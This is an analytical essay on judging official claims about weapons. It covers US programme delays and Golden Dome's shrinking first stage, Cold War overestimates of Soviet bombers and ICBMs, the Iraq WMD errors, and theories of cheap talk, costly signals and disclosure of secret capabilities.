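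GAO also noticed that some programmes keep their final date while the earlier steps slip. In its 2025 assessment, six programmes had delayed their first capability by more than a year. In 2026 only two announced a delay of about that length, but eight others postponed the tests, reviews or production decisions that must come first. The Columbia-class ballistic missile submarine is officially six months behind schedule for initial operational capability, but its first boat is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date. The intermediate steps are more useful to forecasters than the final date, which officials have more reason to protect.

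Shipbuilding delays can last years. Two yards are building the latest version of the Arleigh Burke destroyer, and by June 2025 the thirteen ships after the first were a combined 414 months behind schedule, an average of about two years and eight months each. The average was just over two years in the previous assessment.

The Navy's hypersonic missile, Conventional Prompt Strike, has had the same trouble. It should fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and the Navy is installing it on the *Zumwalt*, a large destroyer. The Navy planned to fire one from the ship in about 2025, then moved the date to 2027. Over the following year installation slipped by roughly nine months, but the Navy did not change the 2027 date. If the firing takes place in 2027, it will be about two years late and will still be a test. The ship's programme office has postponed reporting initial operational capability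 until officials agree on a new test plan.

According to DefenseScoop, a news site that covers military technology, GAO also judged that the Army's and Air Force's hypersonic missiles were at risk of arriving late or before they had been fully demonstrated. A fourth hypersonic missile, meant for Navy aircraft to fire at ships, finished its rapid development phase ahead of schedule but without delivering anything usable, and the Pentagon cancelled it. Scoring only the date would count this program as a success.

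### Polaris and the case for impossible deadlines

American weapons sometimes arrive early. When the Navy began work on Polaris, its first submarine-launched ballistic missile, in the mid-1950s, it expected to have the weapon at sea in about 1963. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the government gave Polaris more money and very high priority, and moved the date up. The submarine *George Washington* left on the first patrol in November 1960 with sixteen missiles, at least two years ahead of the original plan.

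The Navy managed this partly by accepting a shorter range at first. The early missile had a range of about 2,200 km instead of the planned 2,800 km, so its performance score is roughly 80%. To save time, the builders inserted a missile section into an attack submarine already under construction. A longer-range version of the missile followed in 1962, still earlier than the original date.

Optimistic dates are often defended as a way to mobilise effort, not as forecasts, and Polaris is the best evidence for this defence. If a leader gives engineers and contractors ten years to build a weapon, they will probably use all ten. If the leader demands it in five, they might deliver it in seven, so a missed deadline can still be a success. Reagan openly appealed to scientists in his speech, and the Pentagon made a similar argument for urgency with Replicator, its 2023 plan to field thousands of drones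 within two years.

The Pentagon has, in effect, been testing this idea since 2018, when large programmes began to use a fast track meant to take five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it by 2025 started with immature technologies. Nine programmes with several such technologies made limited progress in developing them. By contrast, the F-15EX, an updated version of an old fighter, started with technology that already worked and reached full-rate production within five years.

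This suggests that a tight deadline helps when engineers already know how to build the weapon, and helps much less when they don't, though it is not a proper experiment because the Pentagon chose which programmes to put on the fast track. Russia's rearmament followed a similar pattern, with established designs arriving in quantity and new ones arriving late or not at all.

The defence gives a forecaster no reason to believe the date, though it may excuse the official. If someone chose the date because it was hard to meet, the weapon will probably arrive later. It is more useful to ask whether money and priority followed the announcement, as they did for Polaris.

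### Golden Dome: the same date for a smaller shield

On 20 May 2025 President Donald Trump announced Golden Dome, a missile defense system. He said it would stop nearly every missile fired at the United States, be ready in about three years, and cost $175 billion. An executive order that January had called for a design that could defeat attacks "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", a phrase that covers Russia and China as well as North Korea.

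The Pentagon then said little about what it was building, and in 2025 it barred officials from discussing the programme (Novelly, *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*, 2026). On 17 September 2026, General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, gave the first public details of how it would work. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) sets out the two stages he described. "Decapitation" means a surprise attack on the country's leaders.

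| | Promise of May 2025 | Plan by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it should stop | Nearly all missiles | First stage: decapitation and attacks by "rogue" states |
| When | About three years, or mid-2028 | First stage by 2028, second by 2035 |
| How | A near-complete shield | Existing weapons first, then new ones such as lasers |
| Cost | $175 billion | $185 billion over ten years |

The target date for Golden Dome has barely moved, but less of the shield is now due by then. In November a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the aim was initial operational capability by the summer of 2028, according to *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The complete system is due in 2035, about seven years after the date the president gave.

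In 2028 officials may well announce that the first stage is operating and that the president kept his promise. Read strictly, the promise requires the United States to have a defence by mid-2028 that can stop almost all of a large Russian or Chinese attack, but a loose reading requires only that the Pentagon declare an initial capability against a small attack. The promise remains open on both readings, although under the programme's own schedule the strict version will not be met in time.

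A narrower first version is not necessarily a bad sign. The Navy did much the same with Polaris, and the early version could already do what the Navy wanted, which was to threaten Soviet cities from a submarine that was hard to find. A shield against a few missiles, however, does not do even part of the job of stopping hundreds, because an attacker with that many could fire more than it can handle.

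The cost also depends on what the shield is for. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, calculated that a system that fully carried out the executive order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years. That is an average of $60 billion a year, against $18.5 billion a year for Guetlein's plan. Guetlein has said repeatedly that outside estimators do not understand the design, but the Pentagon kept it secret and refused the CBO's requests for briefings. The September plan suggests that he had a point, because it describes a smaller system, which should cost less. But if so, the $185 billion would not pay for the shield that Trump promised for $175 billion.

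Golden Dome has mostly tested its software so far. The first large tests checked command systems and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). In November Marcia Holmes, the deputy director, announced that the command system had "passed with flying colors" in multiple tests. The programme has released few details, and outsiders cannot assess her claim without knowing what would have counted as a failure.

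The most ambitious part, interceptors based in space, is at an earlier stage. Twelve contractors have passed the first of four milestones in a prize competition, through demonstrations on the ground whose requirements differed between contractors. In flight tests beginning in 2027, the companies will have to send an interceptor to a chosen point in space, which is much easier than hitting an evasive missile. The Space Force will decide on large production contracts only after those tests, if it thinks the interceptors are feasible, so they are very unlikely to contribute much by the summer of 2028.

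Funding has been less certain than it was for Polaris. Congress gave missile defence an extra $24 billion in July 2025. For 2027 the Pentagon requested about $17.5 billion for Golden Dome, nearly all of it through a special budget bill, but the Senate majority leader thought the bill was unlikely to provide the money. In November senators who oversee defence spending proposed about $9.8 billion through the ordinary budget, or 56% of the request, and called for an independent estimate of the programme's cost.

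Programme officials have given different impressions of how much this matters. In August Guetlein warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made funding a priority. Three months later Holmes told an investment bank's conference that the programme was "not concerned" about the temporary budget and had committed all of its existing funds. Each had an audience to persuade, so neither statement is strong evidence. Committing money is also a poor measure of progress. GAO complained in June that the Pentagon often judges success by money spent rather than capability delivered.

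GAO's 12-year average, counted from the executive order, would put Golden Dome's first capability in 2037. That is too pessimistic for the first stage, which mainly connects existing weapons. The second stage depends on lasers, new sensors and quantum technology, and is much more like the programmes GAO found running late.

### What auditors can and cannot change

American officials are still not good at meeting deadlines, despite open budgets and auditors. The 2026 assessment was GAO's 24th, and GAO still describes the Pentagon's schedules as overly optimistic. The Pentagon has agreed with many of GAO's recommendations but has not fully carried them out.

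Auditors do help outsiders learn sooner that a claim was wrong. Congress held its hearing on Patriot fourteen months after Bush's speech. Auditors can also ask for proof. When the Navy office in charge of the E-130J, a new communications aircraft, assured GAO that it was following the recommended practices, GAO printed the assurance but added that the office had provided no documents to support it and that GAO's own analysis indicated otherwise. Analysts of Russia's Sarmat, by contrast, had to rely on satellite photographs and what officials left out of their interviews.

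Comparisons between countries are unfair to the United States because its government is the most open about its failures. GAO can count the delays to thirteen destroyers month by month, whereas a Chinese programme that runs three years late may leave no public trace. A forecaster who counted only known failures would therefore rank the United States as the least reliable.

American openness has limits too. GAO's totals leave out classified programmes, and the Air Force flew its first stealth aircraft for years before admitting they existed. The Army classified its Patriot assessment, which made the evidence hard to debate in public. More recently, staff cuts and reorganisation have weakened the Pentagon's independent testing office, according to Legis1's summary of another GAO report. The changes affect oversight of 173 weapons programmes and, if they last, may make it harder for outsiders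 to tell in 2028 whether a newly declared weapon works.

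## What officials say about a rival's weapons

A forecaster should keep a separate record of governments' claims about their rivals' weapons. Khrushchev could ask his generals how many missiles he had, but American officials had to estimate the number from radar tracks, railway lines and a few photographs, so they could be badly wrong without lying. Their incentives also differed, because a government that wants money for its own weapons, or support for a war, gains little by making the enemy look weak.

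Estimates of how many weapons a rival has are scored like other quantity claims, except that the score can exceed 100% when officials underestimate the number.

### Eight hundred bombers

Between 1955 and 1957, American intelligence agencies forecast a Soviet force of 700 to 800 heavy bombers, which could attack the United States. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* puts the peak Soviet force at 150 bombers, about 20% of the forecast, plus 50 tankers for refuelling.

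The alarm grew after the Moscow flypast of 1955. According to the CIA's later history, analysts could infer from it a total of up to forty heavy bombers. The agencies admitted in 1956 that their evidence was incomplete and that they based their forecasts partly on how Soviet leaders might judge their own requirements. They assumed those leaders would want a large force for attacking America, but Soviet planners cared more about Europe and Asia.

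Better evidence corrected the error within about three years. The CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* counted 65 to 85 heavy bombers in service, while the agencies had projected about 220 for mid-1957. The *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, by the president's son, shows that the forecast for 1960 fell in a single year from 400–600 bombers and tankers to 100–200.

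### From 500 missiles to 25

Until early 1957, U.S. intelligence agencies expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. Later that year, the Soviet Union tested its first ICBM and launched Sputnik. That December, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) predicted that the Soviets would have ten missiles with trained units between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 within two or three years of the first ten. The figures of 100 and 500 were based on what Soviet industry could probably produce, assuming Moscow was in a great hurry.

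The agencies later disagreed about how many launchers the Soviet Union would have in mid-1961. The true number was four.

| Date of estimate | Main or CIA figure | Army and Navy | State Department | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | About 140 | Near 200 | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | Between 150 and 200 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "A few" | 75–125 | At least 120 |
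| September 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | 10–25 | About 50 |

The 1960 figures come from the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* and the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961) explains how the analysts arrived at 50–100. They first considered production, which they had traced to the city of Kuibyshev. They could not identify the factory, so they assumed that one large plant was making 10 to 15 missiles a month. Such a plant would have supplied 125 to 200 missiles for operational use by mid-1961, so production was not the limiting factor.

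The analysts then examined about 100 areas suspected of containing bases and ruled out all but about a dozen, none of which was confirmed. They guessed that a typical base had four or six launchers, as bases for shorter-range missiles did. Finally, they used their "sense of the tempo" of the programme to choose a rate of 50 to 100 new launchers a year. In a footnote, they reported a secret source's account of senior Soviet officers saying that talk of hundreds of ICBMs was only "idle talk" for the present, but they did not lower their figure to match.

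The Air Force and the CIA disagreed mainly about why nobody had found the missiles. The Air Force thought secrecy was the reason. It had what it considered reasonably good evidence for six areas and about twenty more under study, and it argued that if some proved to be mistakes, others would undoubtedly replace them. No search could have disproved this argument because, as Day recounts, Air Force generals could always say the missiles were in territory that American spy planes had not photographed.

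Army and Navy intelligence drew the opposite conclusion. They thought that any large deployment of such a heavy missile, which depended on railways, would have left traces. The CIA took a position in between, believing that Moscow was deploying the missile steadily but without haste. (Day writes that CIA analysts argued for no more than a dozen, but the agency's own briefing notes of May 1961 give 50–100.)

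The agencies also disagreed about what the Soviets wanted. The Air Force believed they were seeking "decisive military superiority", which would take many hundreds of missiles, while the CIA thought they wanted enough to deter an attack or to strike first if war seemed imminent. These beliefs affected how analysts read the evidence. When Soviet ICBM tests stopped for a long period in 1958–59, the Air Force concluded that the missile worked and was being deployed. The CIA, the Army and the Navy suspected technical trouble, and Garthoff writes that they were right.

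The main estimate of Soviet ICBM strength fell sharply in September 1961. On 6 September, *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 61* (Cabell, 1961) told the White House on the CIA's behalf that 50–100 was "probably too high". The agency had assumed a steady deployment of the first Soviet ICBM, but it now believed Soviet leaders had chosen to build only a few and wait for a better missile. Two weeks later, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) lowered the range to 10–25.

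The change came from satellite photographs, which had let the agencies positively identify ICBM bases for the first time and had given them good coverage of more than half the areas where bases were most likely. Two of the five confirmed or possible bases were in places they had not previously suspected. The Air Force still disagreed, estimating about 50 launchers.

The agencies forecast the number of Soviet launchers in 1964 better than they counted those in place in 1961. In June 1961 the main estimate for mid-1964 was 200–400 launchers, and the Army and Navy expected 150–300. Garthoff gives the actual number as 209. The agencies correctly judged that Moscow wanted a few hundred missiles but did not realize that it had barely started. The Air Force's forecast of 850 was about four times the actual number.

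John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine writes that Kennedy knew this was false, because the CIA and others had briefed the candidates. The official estimates make this doubtful, since they would have given a candidate who believed them reason to worry. The CIA's director briefed Kennedy on 23 July, and nine days later the intelligence agencies approved an estimate in which even the lowest forecast was 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1963.

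### Worst cases and budgets

Garthoff attributes much of the exaggeration to worst-case estimating, in which analysts report the most dangerous plausible figure instead of the most likely one. Analysts thought this was prudent because an underestimate might lose a war, whereas an overestimate would only waste money. Garthoff objects that an overestimate could also lead to an American build-up against an imaginary threat, which could provoke a real one.

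Officials sometimes plan for a stronger rival than they believe they face. The Army's intelligence chief did so in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the estimate of August 1960. He believed that at the start of 1960 the Soviets could have fired only a few ICBMs in an emergency, probably from test sites. For planning purposes, however, he thought it prudent to assume that they already had a first operational force. That assumption may be sensible for someone deciding how to protect bomber bases, but it would mislead a forecaster who took it for the chief's actual belief.

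In June 1961, State Department intelligence gave separate figures for the probable number of launchers (75–125) and the highest possible number (200), and said that 200 was definitely less likely than 100. Public statements rarely make this distinction. When an official says that a rival "could" have a weapon or has "up to" a certain number, the claim is usually best read as the top of a range.

Budgets mattered as well, because a large Soviet force strengthened the Air Force's case for more of the bombers it flew and the land-based ICBMs it would operate. Arms Control Wonk (2012) notes that supporters of air power were already warning of a bomber gap in 1948, and pressed harder for American production after the 1955 flypast. A history of the U-2 spy plane, reposted online as *Metz, France*, reports that photographs of nine Soviet bases showed none of the new Bison heavy bombers, which let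 the White House refuse Air Force requests for more B-52s.

The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, which may explain why their estimates were the lowest and the Air Force's the highest, but not why nearly everyone's were too high. The State Department had no missiles to buy, yet its figures were nearly as high as the Air Force's. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who advised the White House, thought in 1958 that the official estimate sounded too low. *Memorandum From Briber to Killian* reports that he expected close to 100 Soviet ICBMs by the end of 1959 and agreed with the forecast of 500 in 1961–62.

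### Lasers at Sary Shagan

In the 1980s the Pentagon published an illustrated booklet, *Soviet Military Power*, almost every year. Several editions said that the Soviet Union already had ground-based lasers that could interfere with American satellites. A well-known painting showed one at Sary Shagan, a test site in Kazakhstan, firing a beam into the sky. In July 1989 Soviet officials let American scientists and members of Congress visit the site. The visitors found lasers much too weak to destroy a satellite or a missile.

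The hosts chose what to show, so the visit could not rule out a stronger laser elsewhere. The Soviet Union had spent years trying to build laser weapons but had not fielded one that could shoot down missiles. The booklet's wording was also careful, since "interfere" might mean only dazzling a satellite's camera, which takes far less power than destroying the satellite. The claim may have been true in that weaker sense, but the painting suggested a laser that could destroy satellites.

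The booklets were more accurate about weapons that were easier to observe. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Military Power* reports that an early edition credited the new Oscar-class submarine with 24 long-range anti-ship missiles, which was correct.

### The missing Iraqi stockpiles

In August 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. That October the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, probably including 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agent, and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the chemical figure to the United Nations in February 2003, six weeks before the invasion.

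The Iraq Survey Group, which the American government sent to find the weapons, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Searchers found some old chemical shells but no stockpiles, so the existence claims were false and the quantity claim scores roughly zero. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about these weapons. The agencies were right that Iraq was building missiles that exceeded the United Nations' 150 km range limit, as inspectors confirmed before the war.

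The agencies were partly reacting to an earlier mistake. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found an Iraqi nuclear programme much larger than American intelligence had thought, so analysts were reluctant to treat a lack of evidence as reassuring. They also relied heavily on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. His account appeared in many reports, which made it look better supported than it was.

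The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressured analysts to change their conclusions, but public statements were more confident than the secret estimate, which contained dissents. State Department intelligence doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Air Force, which had been badly wrong in 1961, correctly doubted that Iraqi drones were mainly for spreading chemical or biological agents. Looking for dissents like these can help a forecaster, but their absence from a speech does not show whether analysts agreed.

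### Russian warheads since 2020

In 2020 US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, predicted a significant increase in Russia's non-strategic nuclear warheads, which are used on shorter-range weapons. In May 2026 Kristensen and colleagues wrote that the increase had not happened. The American government has for several years estimated that Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 of these warheads, and in March 2026 Strategic Command said "up to 2,000".

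The prediction covered the following decade, so by the usual rule it stays open until 2030. It is also hard to score because "significant" has no numerical definition, and the official range is so wide that the stockpile could grow by half and still fall within it.

Kristensen and colleagues estimate 1,794 such warheads, but this adds little independent support for Strategic Command's figure. They raised their estimate this year largely because Strategic Command had published its own total for the Russian arsenal. They warn of an "echo chamber" in which reports cite one another, often without the reader knowing, and much of the information originally comes from an American military that favours worst cases.

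### Errors in the other direction

Garthoff's review of estimates of Soviet forces shows that officials do not always overstate a rival's strength, so a forecaster cannot correct their figures by simply marking every one down.

| Subject of the estimate | Estimate | Actual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers, forecast in 1955–57 | 700–800 | At most 150 | About 20% |
| ICBM launchers in mid-1961, estimated that June | 50–100 | 4 | 4–8% |
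| Soviet military personnel, estimated in 1958 | 4.3 million | About 3.6 million | About 84% |
| Medium bombers, forecast in 1954–57 | About 700 | Over 1,400 by 1960 | Over 200% |
| Medium-range missile launchers, forecast in 1960 | 250 | 709 at the peak | About 284% |

In the same years, the same agencies greatly overestimated how many Soviet weapons could reach America and greatly underestimated how many could reach only Europe and Asia. Garthoff blames their tendency to assume that Soviet planners shared American priorities. The personnel figure is a reason not to dismiss a rival's own statements. Khrushchev himself announced the 3.6 million in January 1960, and the American agencies accepted it as substantially correct after a review.

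After overestimating the number of Soviet ICBM launchers during the missile gap, U.S. intelligence agencies underestimated it in the 1960s. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* finds that the two errors were about equal in number of launchers, though the later one was a much smaller share of the larger force. The Soviet Union had 40,000 troops in Cuba in 1962, many more than American officials had thought. China later developed a stealth fighter sooner than American officials had expected.

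Some accusations also hold up. In 2014 the Obama administration said that Russia had developed and tested a cruise missile, the 9M729, that broke a treaty banning such weapons. Russia denied it. In early 2026, according to Kristensen and colleagues, debris in Ukraine confirmed that Russia had used the missile in the war. The debris shows that the missile exists, but it does not by itself establish the missile's range, on which the treaty violation depended.

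The record therefore supports a rule only under certain conditions. Officials are most likely to overstate a rival's weapons when they have little direct evidence, when the weapon would threaten their own country, and when they reason from what the rival could build or what they assume it wants. They are less likely to overstate when they can count the weapons, and they may well guess too low if the rival's priorities differ from their own. This rule rests on a small number of cases, most of them famous because the officials were wrong.

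## Why leaders exaggerate, understate or say nothing

Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force, Chinese officials retracted an accurate forecast about the J-20, and Putin once admitted that Sarmat was not yet deployed. Forecasters who can work out what a speaker gains from being believed can often guess the direction of the error before checking outside evidence. Political scientists have several theories about these incentives, and the national records support some better than others.

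### A boast that either side would make

Suppose a state has either 100 missiles or ten, and its rival thinks the two are equally likely. The rival would give up a disputed island to a state with 100 missiles but not to one with ten. The state loses nothing by claiming to have 100 missiles and might win the island, so it will make the claim in either case. The claim therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the rival should still put the chance of 100 missiles at 50%. Economists call this kind of statement cheap talk, and it can be worthless as evidence even when it is true.

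Now suppose the state fires 30 missiles into the ocean in one afternoon, where the rival's ships can count them. If it has 100 missiles, the launch might cost $1 billion. If it has ten, it would first have to build 20 more, which might cost $12 billion. Only a state with 100 missiles would pay for the launch, because the island is worth more than $1 billion and less than $12 billion. The launch is therefore a costly signal, and the rival should believe it. The absence of a launch also suggests that the state is weak, since a strong state would have had good reason to go ahead.

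A show of strength is evidence of a capability only if a state without that capability could not have staged it. The flight of the R-7 in August 1957 showed that the Soviet Union had an ICBM that could fly, but not how many it had, because a country with one missile could have made that flight as easily as a country with 500.

Statements can have consequences for the leaders who make them. A leader might lose the trust of allies or voters if a boast turns out to be false, and some statements, such as Putin's admission about Sarmat, go against the speaker's interest.

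An episode from the American Civil War shows the difference between a claim and a signal. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) describes how Confederate forces surrounded a Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky, in September 1862. They had already demanded its surrender several times and had lost a battle there. When they announced that they now had overwhelming strength, the Union commander, John Wilder, refused to take their word for it and asked to see the army. A Confederate general took him along the lines, where he counted the guns, and Wilder surrendered. The claim was true (there were about 24,000 Confederates), but Wilder had no reason to believe it until he saw them.

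### When the strong also hide

Lindsey argues that strong states may prefer not to show their strength even when they easily could, contrary to what the missile example suggests, because the information that would persuade a rival to make concessions can also help it choose the right defence.

The following figures are invented but fit his model. An attacker can strike in the north or the south, and the defender has to choose which side to guard. Both know that an attack in the north succeeds 40% of the time if the defender is guarding the south and 20% of the time if not. Only the attacker knows its chances in the south:

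| Attacker | South unguarded | South guarded |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 40% |
| Weak | 20% | 10% |

If the two sides fight, each loses the equivalent of 5% of the prize. If a strong attacker reveals its plan, the defender guards the south and the two sides settle without fighting. The attacker gets 40% of the prize, in line with its chance of winning. If the attacker keeps quiet and the defender guards the north with probability *q*, fighting is worth 0.8*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) − 0.05 to the attacker, which is more than the 0.4 from settling whenever *q* is above one in eight.

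A weak attacker, whose best route is the north, would get 20% by revealing that. It does better by keeping quiet and fighting whenever *q* is below three in four. Between those two values, both kinds of attacker do better by hiding the truth and fighting, even though either could prove its strength without using any resources. The defender can try to prevent war with an early offer, but Lindsey shows that the offer does not always rise enough to do so.

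In this model, the defender cannot tell which kind of attacker it faces, either from the attacker's silence or from its willingness to fight. Lindsey's examples come from the Second World War. Before invading Sicily in 1943, the Allies drew German forces away by pretending to have a large army ready to attack Greece. In 1944 they hid the mobile harbours that made a landing in Normandy practical.

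The theory explains secrecy about plans better than secrecy about weapons, because announcing a new missile does not usually reveal where its owner would aim it. The theory applies most directly when a war or surprise move is close, as when the Soviet Union secretly shipped missiles to Cuba in 1962.

### Secrets that stop working

Some military capabilities, unlike tanks, depend on the enemy not knowing about them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of reported American methods for disabling North Korean missiles before launch with cyber and electronic attacks. North Korea could fix the weaknesses these methods exploit if it knew what they were.

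A secret weapon can't deter a rival who doesn't know about it, and announcing it without proof gives the rival little reason to believe the claim. Proof may be convincing, but it can also show the rival how to defeat the weapon. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, described how the Pentagon handled this trade-off: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

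In *Conceal or Reveal?*, published in the winter of 2019–20, Green and Long tried to predict whether a government will reveal a secret military capability or conceal it. They argue that revealing one can benefit a state in a long peacetime rivalry, whereas earlier scholars had stressed how little reason states have to do so. In their view, the decision depends on how unique the capability is and how well the rival could respond. A government is more likely to reveal a capability if it could replace it and the rival would be slow to counter it. It will probably conceal a capability that is irreplaceable and cheap to counter.

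Their main case is the American hunt for Soviet ballistic missile submarines. During the 1960s, the United States became very good at tracking these boats. Revealing this ability to Moscow might have had a strong political effect, but American leaders kept it secret because they feared the Soviets would build quieter submarines. A spy ring later revealed it to the Soviets, who did respond, and the United States took years to recover some of its tracking ability.

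The value of the secret also changed over time. In *Article Review 145*, a review of the longer article, Holmes (2020) describes how short-range missiles at first forced Soviet submarines to sail fairly close to the American coast. Longer-range missiles later let them stay in protected waters near home, and they had more reason to do so as Western methods of finding them improved. Both governments periodically had to reconsider what to reveal. Green and Long find that the case confirms their predictions. It is a single case, though, and the theory would be easier to trust if someone had also applied it to Soviet or Chinese secrets.

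Two shorter cases show the theory's opposite extremes. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called Canopy Wing in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet command of nuclear forces. The Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, and Washington did not mention the programme. But after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about it. The ability to intercept them was useful but hardly unique, and changing procedures would have been expensive for the Soviet air defence forces.

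Holmes objects that governments can reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. He adds that extreme secrecy can weaken a weapon if its crews can never practise with it under realistic conditions. To show that appearances can also mislead, he cites the strategist Edward Luttwak, who noticed that Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns in plain view and looked invincible, while American ships hid better missiles inside their hulls.

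### Stealth aircraft and a rigged target

The F-117, the first operational stealth attack aircraft, first flew in 1981, but the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until November 1988. The Air Force publicly displayed the B-2 stealth bomber the same month. *Selective Disclosure*, a think-tank study (Mahnken, 2020), uses both aircraft as examples of secret programmes that the government later chose to reveal. Mahnken (2021) argues that the disclosures helped impose costs on the Soviet Union, which had no easy way to counter stealth. It is hard to say how much the disclosures added to those costs, because the Soviet military already gave air defence a high priority.

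Green and Long describe a possible deception behind the public announcements, in which the United States allegedly fed Soviet intelligence false technical details about stealth, mixed with enough truth to show that the aircraft were a real threat. In 1988 the CIA judged that the Soviets could better anticipate such threats but found no sign that they had a system for countering stealth. This is consistent with a successful deception, but the Soviets might also have failed because the problem was difficult.

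Mahnken's criteria for disclosure overlap with those of Green and Long. A government should ask how much the rival cares about the capability, how the rival's bureaucracy will react, and how quickly and cheaply the rival could respond. It should also ask whether its own engineers have the next step ready, since losing one advantage matters less if they do.

Mahnken also uses the Homing Overlay Experiment, a series of American missile defence tests, as an example of revealing a capability by demonstrating it. In 1983 and 1984 the US Army launched four interceptors at dummy warheads over the Pacific. The first three missed and the fourth hit. Ten years later, Congress's auditors reported that the Pentagon had secretly planned to set off an explosive in the target if an interceptor passed close enough, so that Soviet observers would think it had hit. The auditors found that the early interceptors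 had missed by too much for the Pentagon to use the trick, and that officials had dropped the plan before the successful test. But the Army had heated the target to make it easier for the interceptor to find.

If the trick had worked, the demonstration would have been no better evidence than a verbal claim, because a country without a working interceptor can also blow up its own target. Forecasters should therefore ask who prepared the target and what outsiders could measure for themselves.

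Mahnken recommends that the United States sometimes hint at weapons that do not exist, or reveal ones it has abandoned, so that rivals waste money responding. There is no sign that the Pentagon has adopted this as a general policy. If it did, vague American hints about secret breakthroughs would deserve less weight than they do now, even from officials with no budget to defend.

### Voters, budget committees and arms buyers

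Leaders often aim claims about weapons at a domestic audience. Putin promised 2,300 modern tanks two weeks before a presidential election, and Kennedy campaigned on a missile gap that did not exist. A candidate benefits from such a claim on election day, but evidence against it may take years to appear.

Officials who need money have a similar incentive. The article *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* finds that American programme managers sometimes misrepresent a weapon's prospects to win funding, and that competition between the armed services makes this worse. In 1961 Richard Morse, the Army's director of research and development, testified that no competent technical person he knew questioned any part of Nike Zeus, an early missile defence system. Five years later the secretary of the Army said that engineers had solved all the major problems of its successor, Nike-X. The United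 States opened one missile defence site in 1975 and closed it within months because of its cost and doubts that it could stop a large attack.

Other weapons did not get even that far. Navy officials called the rail gun, which fires projectiles with electricity instead of explosives, a revolutionary weapon. The Navy spent about $500 million on it over fifteen years and cancelled it in 2021, partly because the barrels wore out quickly. Sheila Widnall, who ran the Air Force in the 1990s, said a laser carried by a Boeing 747 might rank with the atomic bomb and the jet engine. The Pentagon put the aircraft into storage in 2011.

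These officials may well have believed what they said. The same article attributes excessive optimism to budgets and to ordinary psychology, including the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Forecasters don't have to decide whether an official is sincere, because sincere and insincere optimism both inflate the claim. But the article's examples were selected to illustrate excessive optimism. Precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft also raised high hopes, and they worked well in the 1991 Gulf War.

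Budget incentives can produce understatement too. An official who wants a new fighter has reason to describe the current one as obsolete, and may exaggerate both its faults and the replacement's virtues in the same testimony.

Arms makers need to impress foreign customers as well as their own governments. A customer can ask for a trial before paying, so a sale after a demanding trial is better evidence of capability than a factory director's speech or a model at an arms show, though the customer may also be buying for political reasons.

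### Reading Goebbels for the date of the V-weapons

Governments sometimes make promises to their own people that would be painful to break. During the Second World War, British analysts used this idea to study German threats of a secret weapon. Alexander George, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, examined their work in a 1959 book about wartime propaganda analysis. A review in the CIA's files, *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, calls the British analysis brilliant.

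The analysts had good reasons to be cautious. In September 1939 a speech by Hitler alarmed people in Britain who thought it mentioned a secret weapon. R. V. Jones, a British scientist in air intelligence, recalled in CIA's *Scientific Intelligence* that the speech had been mistranslated and mentioned no such weapon. A later British government paper, quoted by History Commons, noted that German propaganda had talked of a secret weapon throughout the war and that such talk was not significant by itself. The public was sceptical too. When German sources threatened England with a rocket barrage, 59% of Britons polled thought they were bluffing, according to TIME's *One Fell Stroke*.

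The British analysts reached a different conclusion in three steps:

1. They assumed that German propaganda would not deliberately mislead the German people about an increase in German power. If it promised them a new weapon, Germany probably had one.
2. They assumed that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, would be careful not to promise retaliation too long before Germany could deliver it.
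3. They estimated that he would allow himself three months at most. The timing of the promises therefore gave them a range of dates for when German leaders expected to use the weapon.

The second step treats the promise as something close to a costly signal. Goebbels risked nothing by threatening the British, but if he raised hopes at home and no weapon appeared, he would have to deal with the disappointment. *First Results of the V-1*, from the German Propaganda Archive, notes that once the weapons appeared, they gave Germans welcome hope but also made them overconfident.

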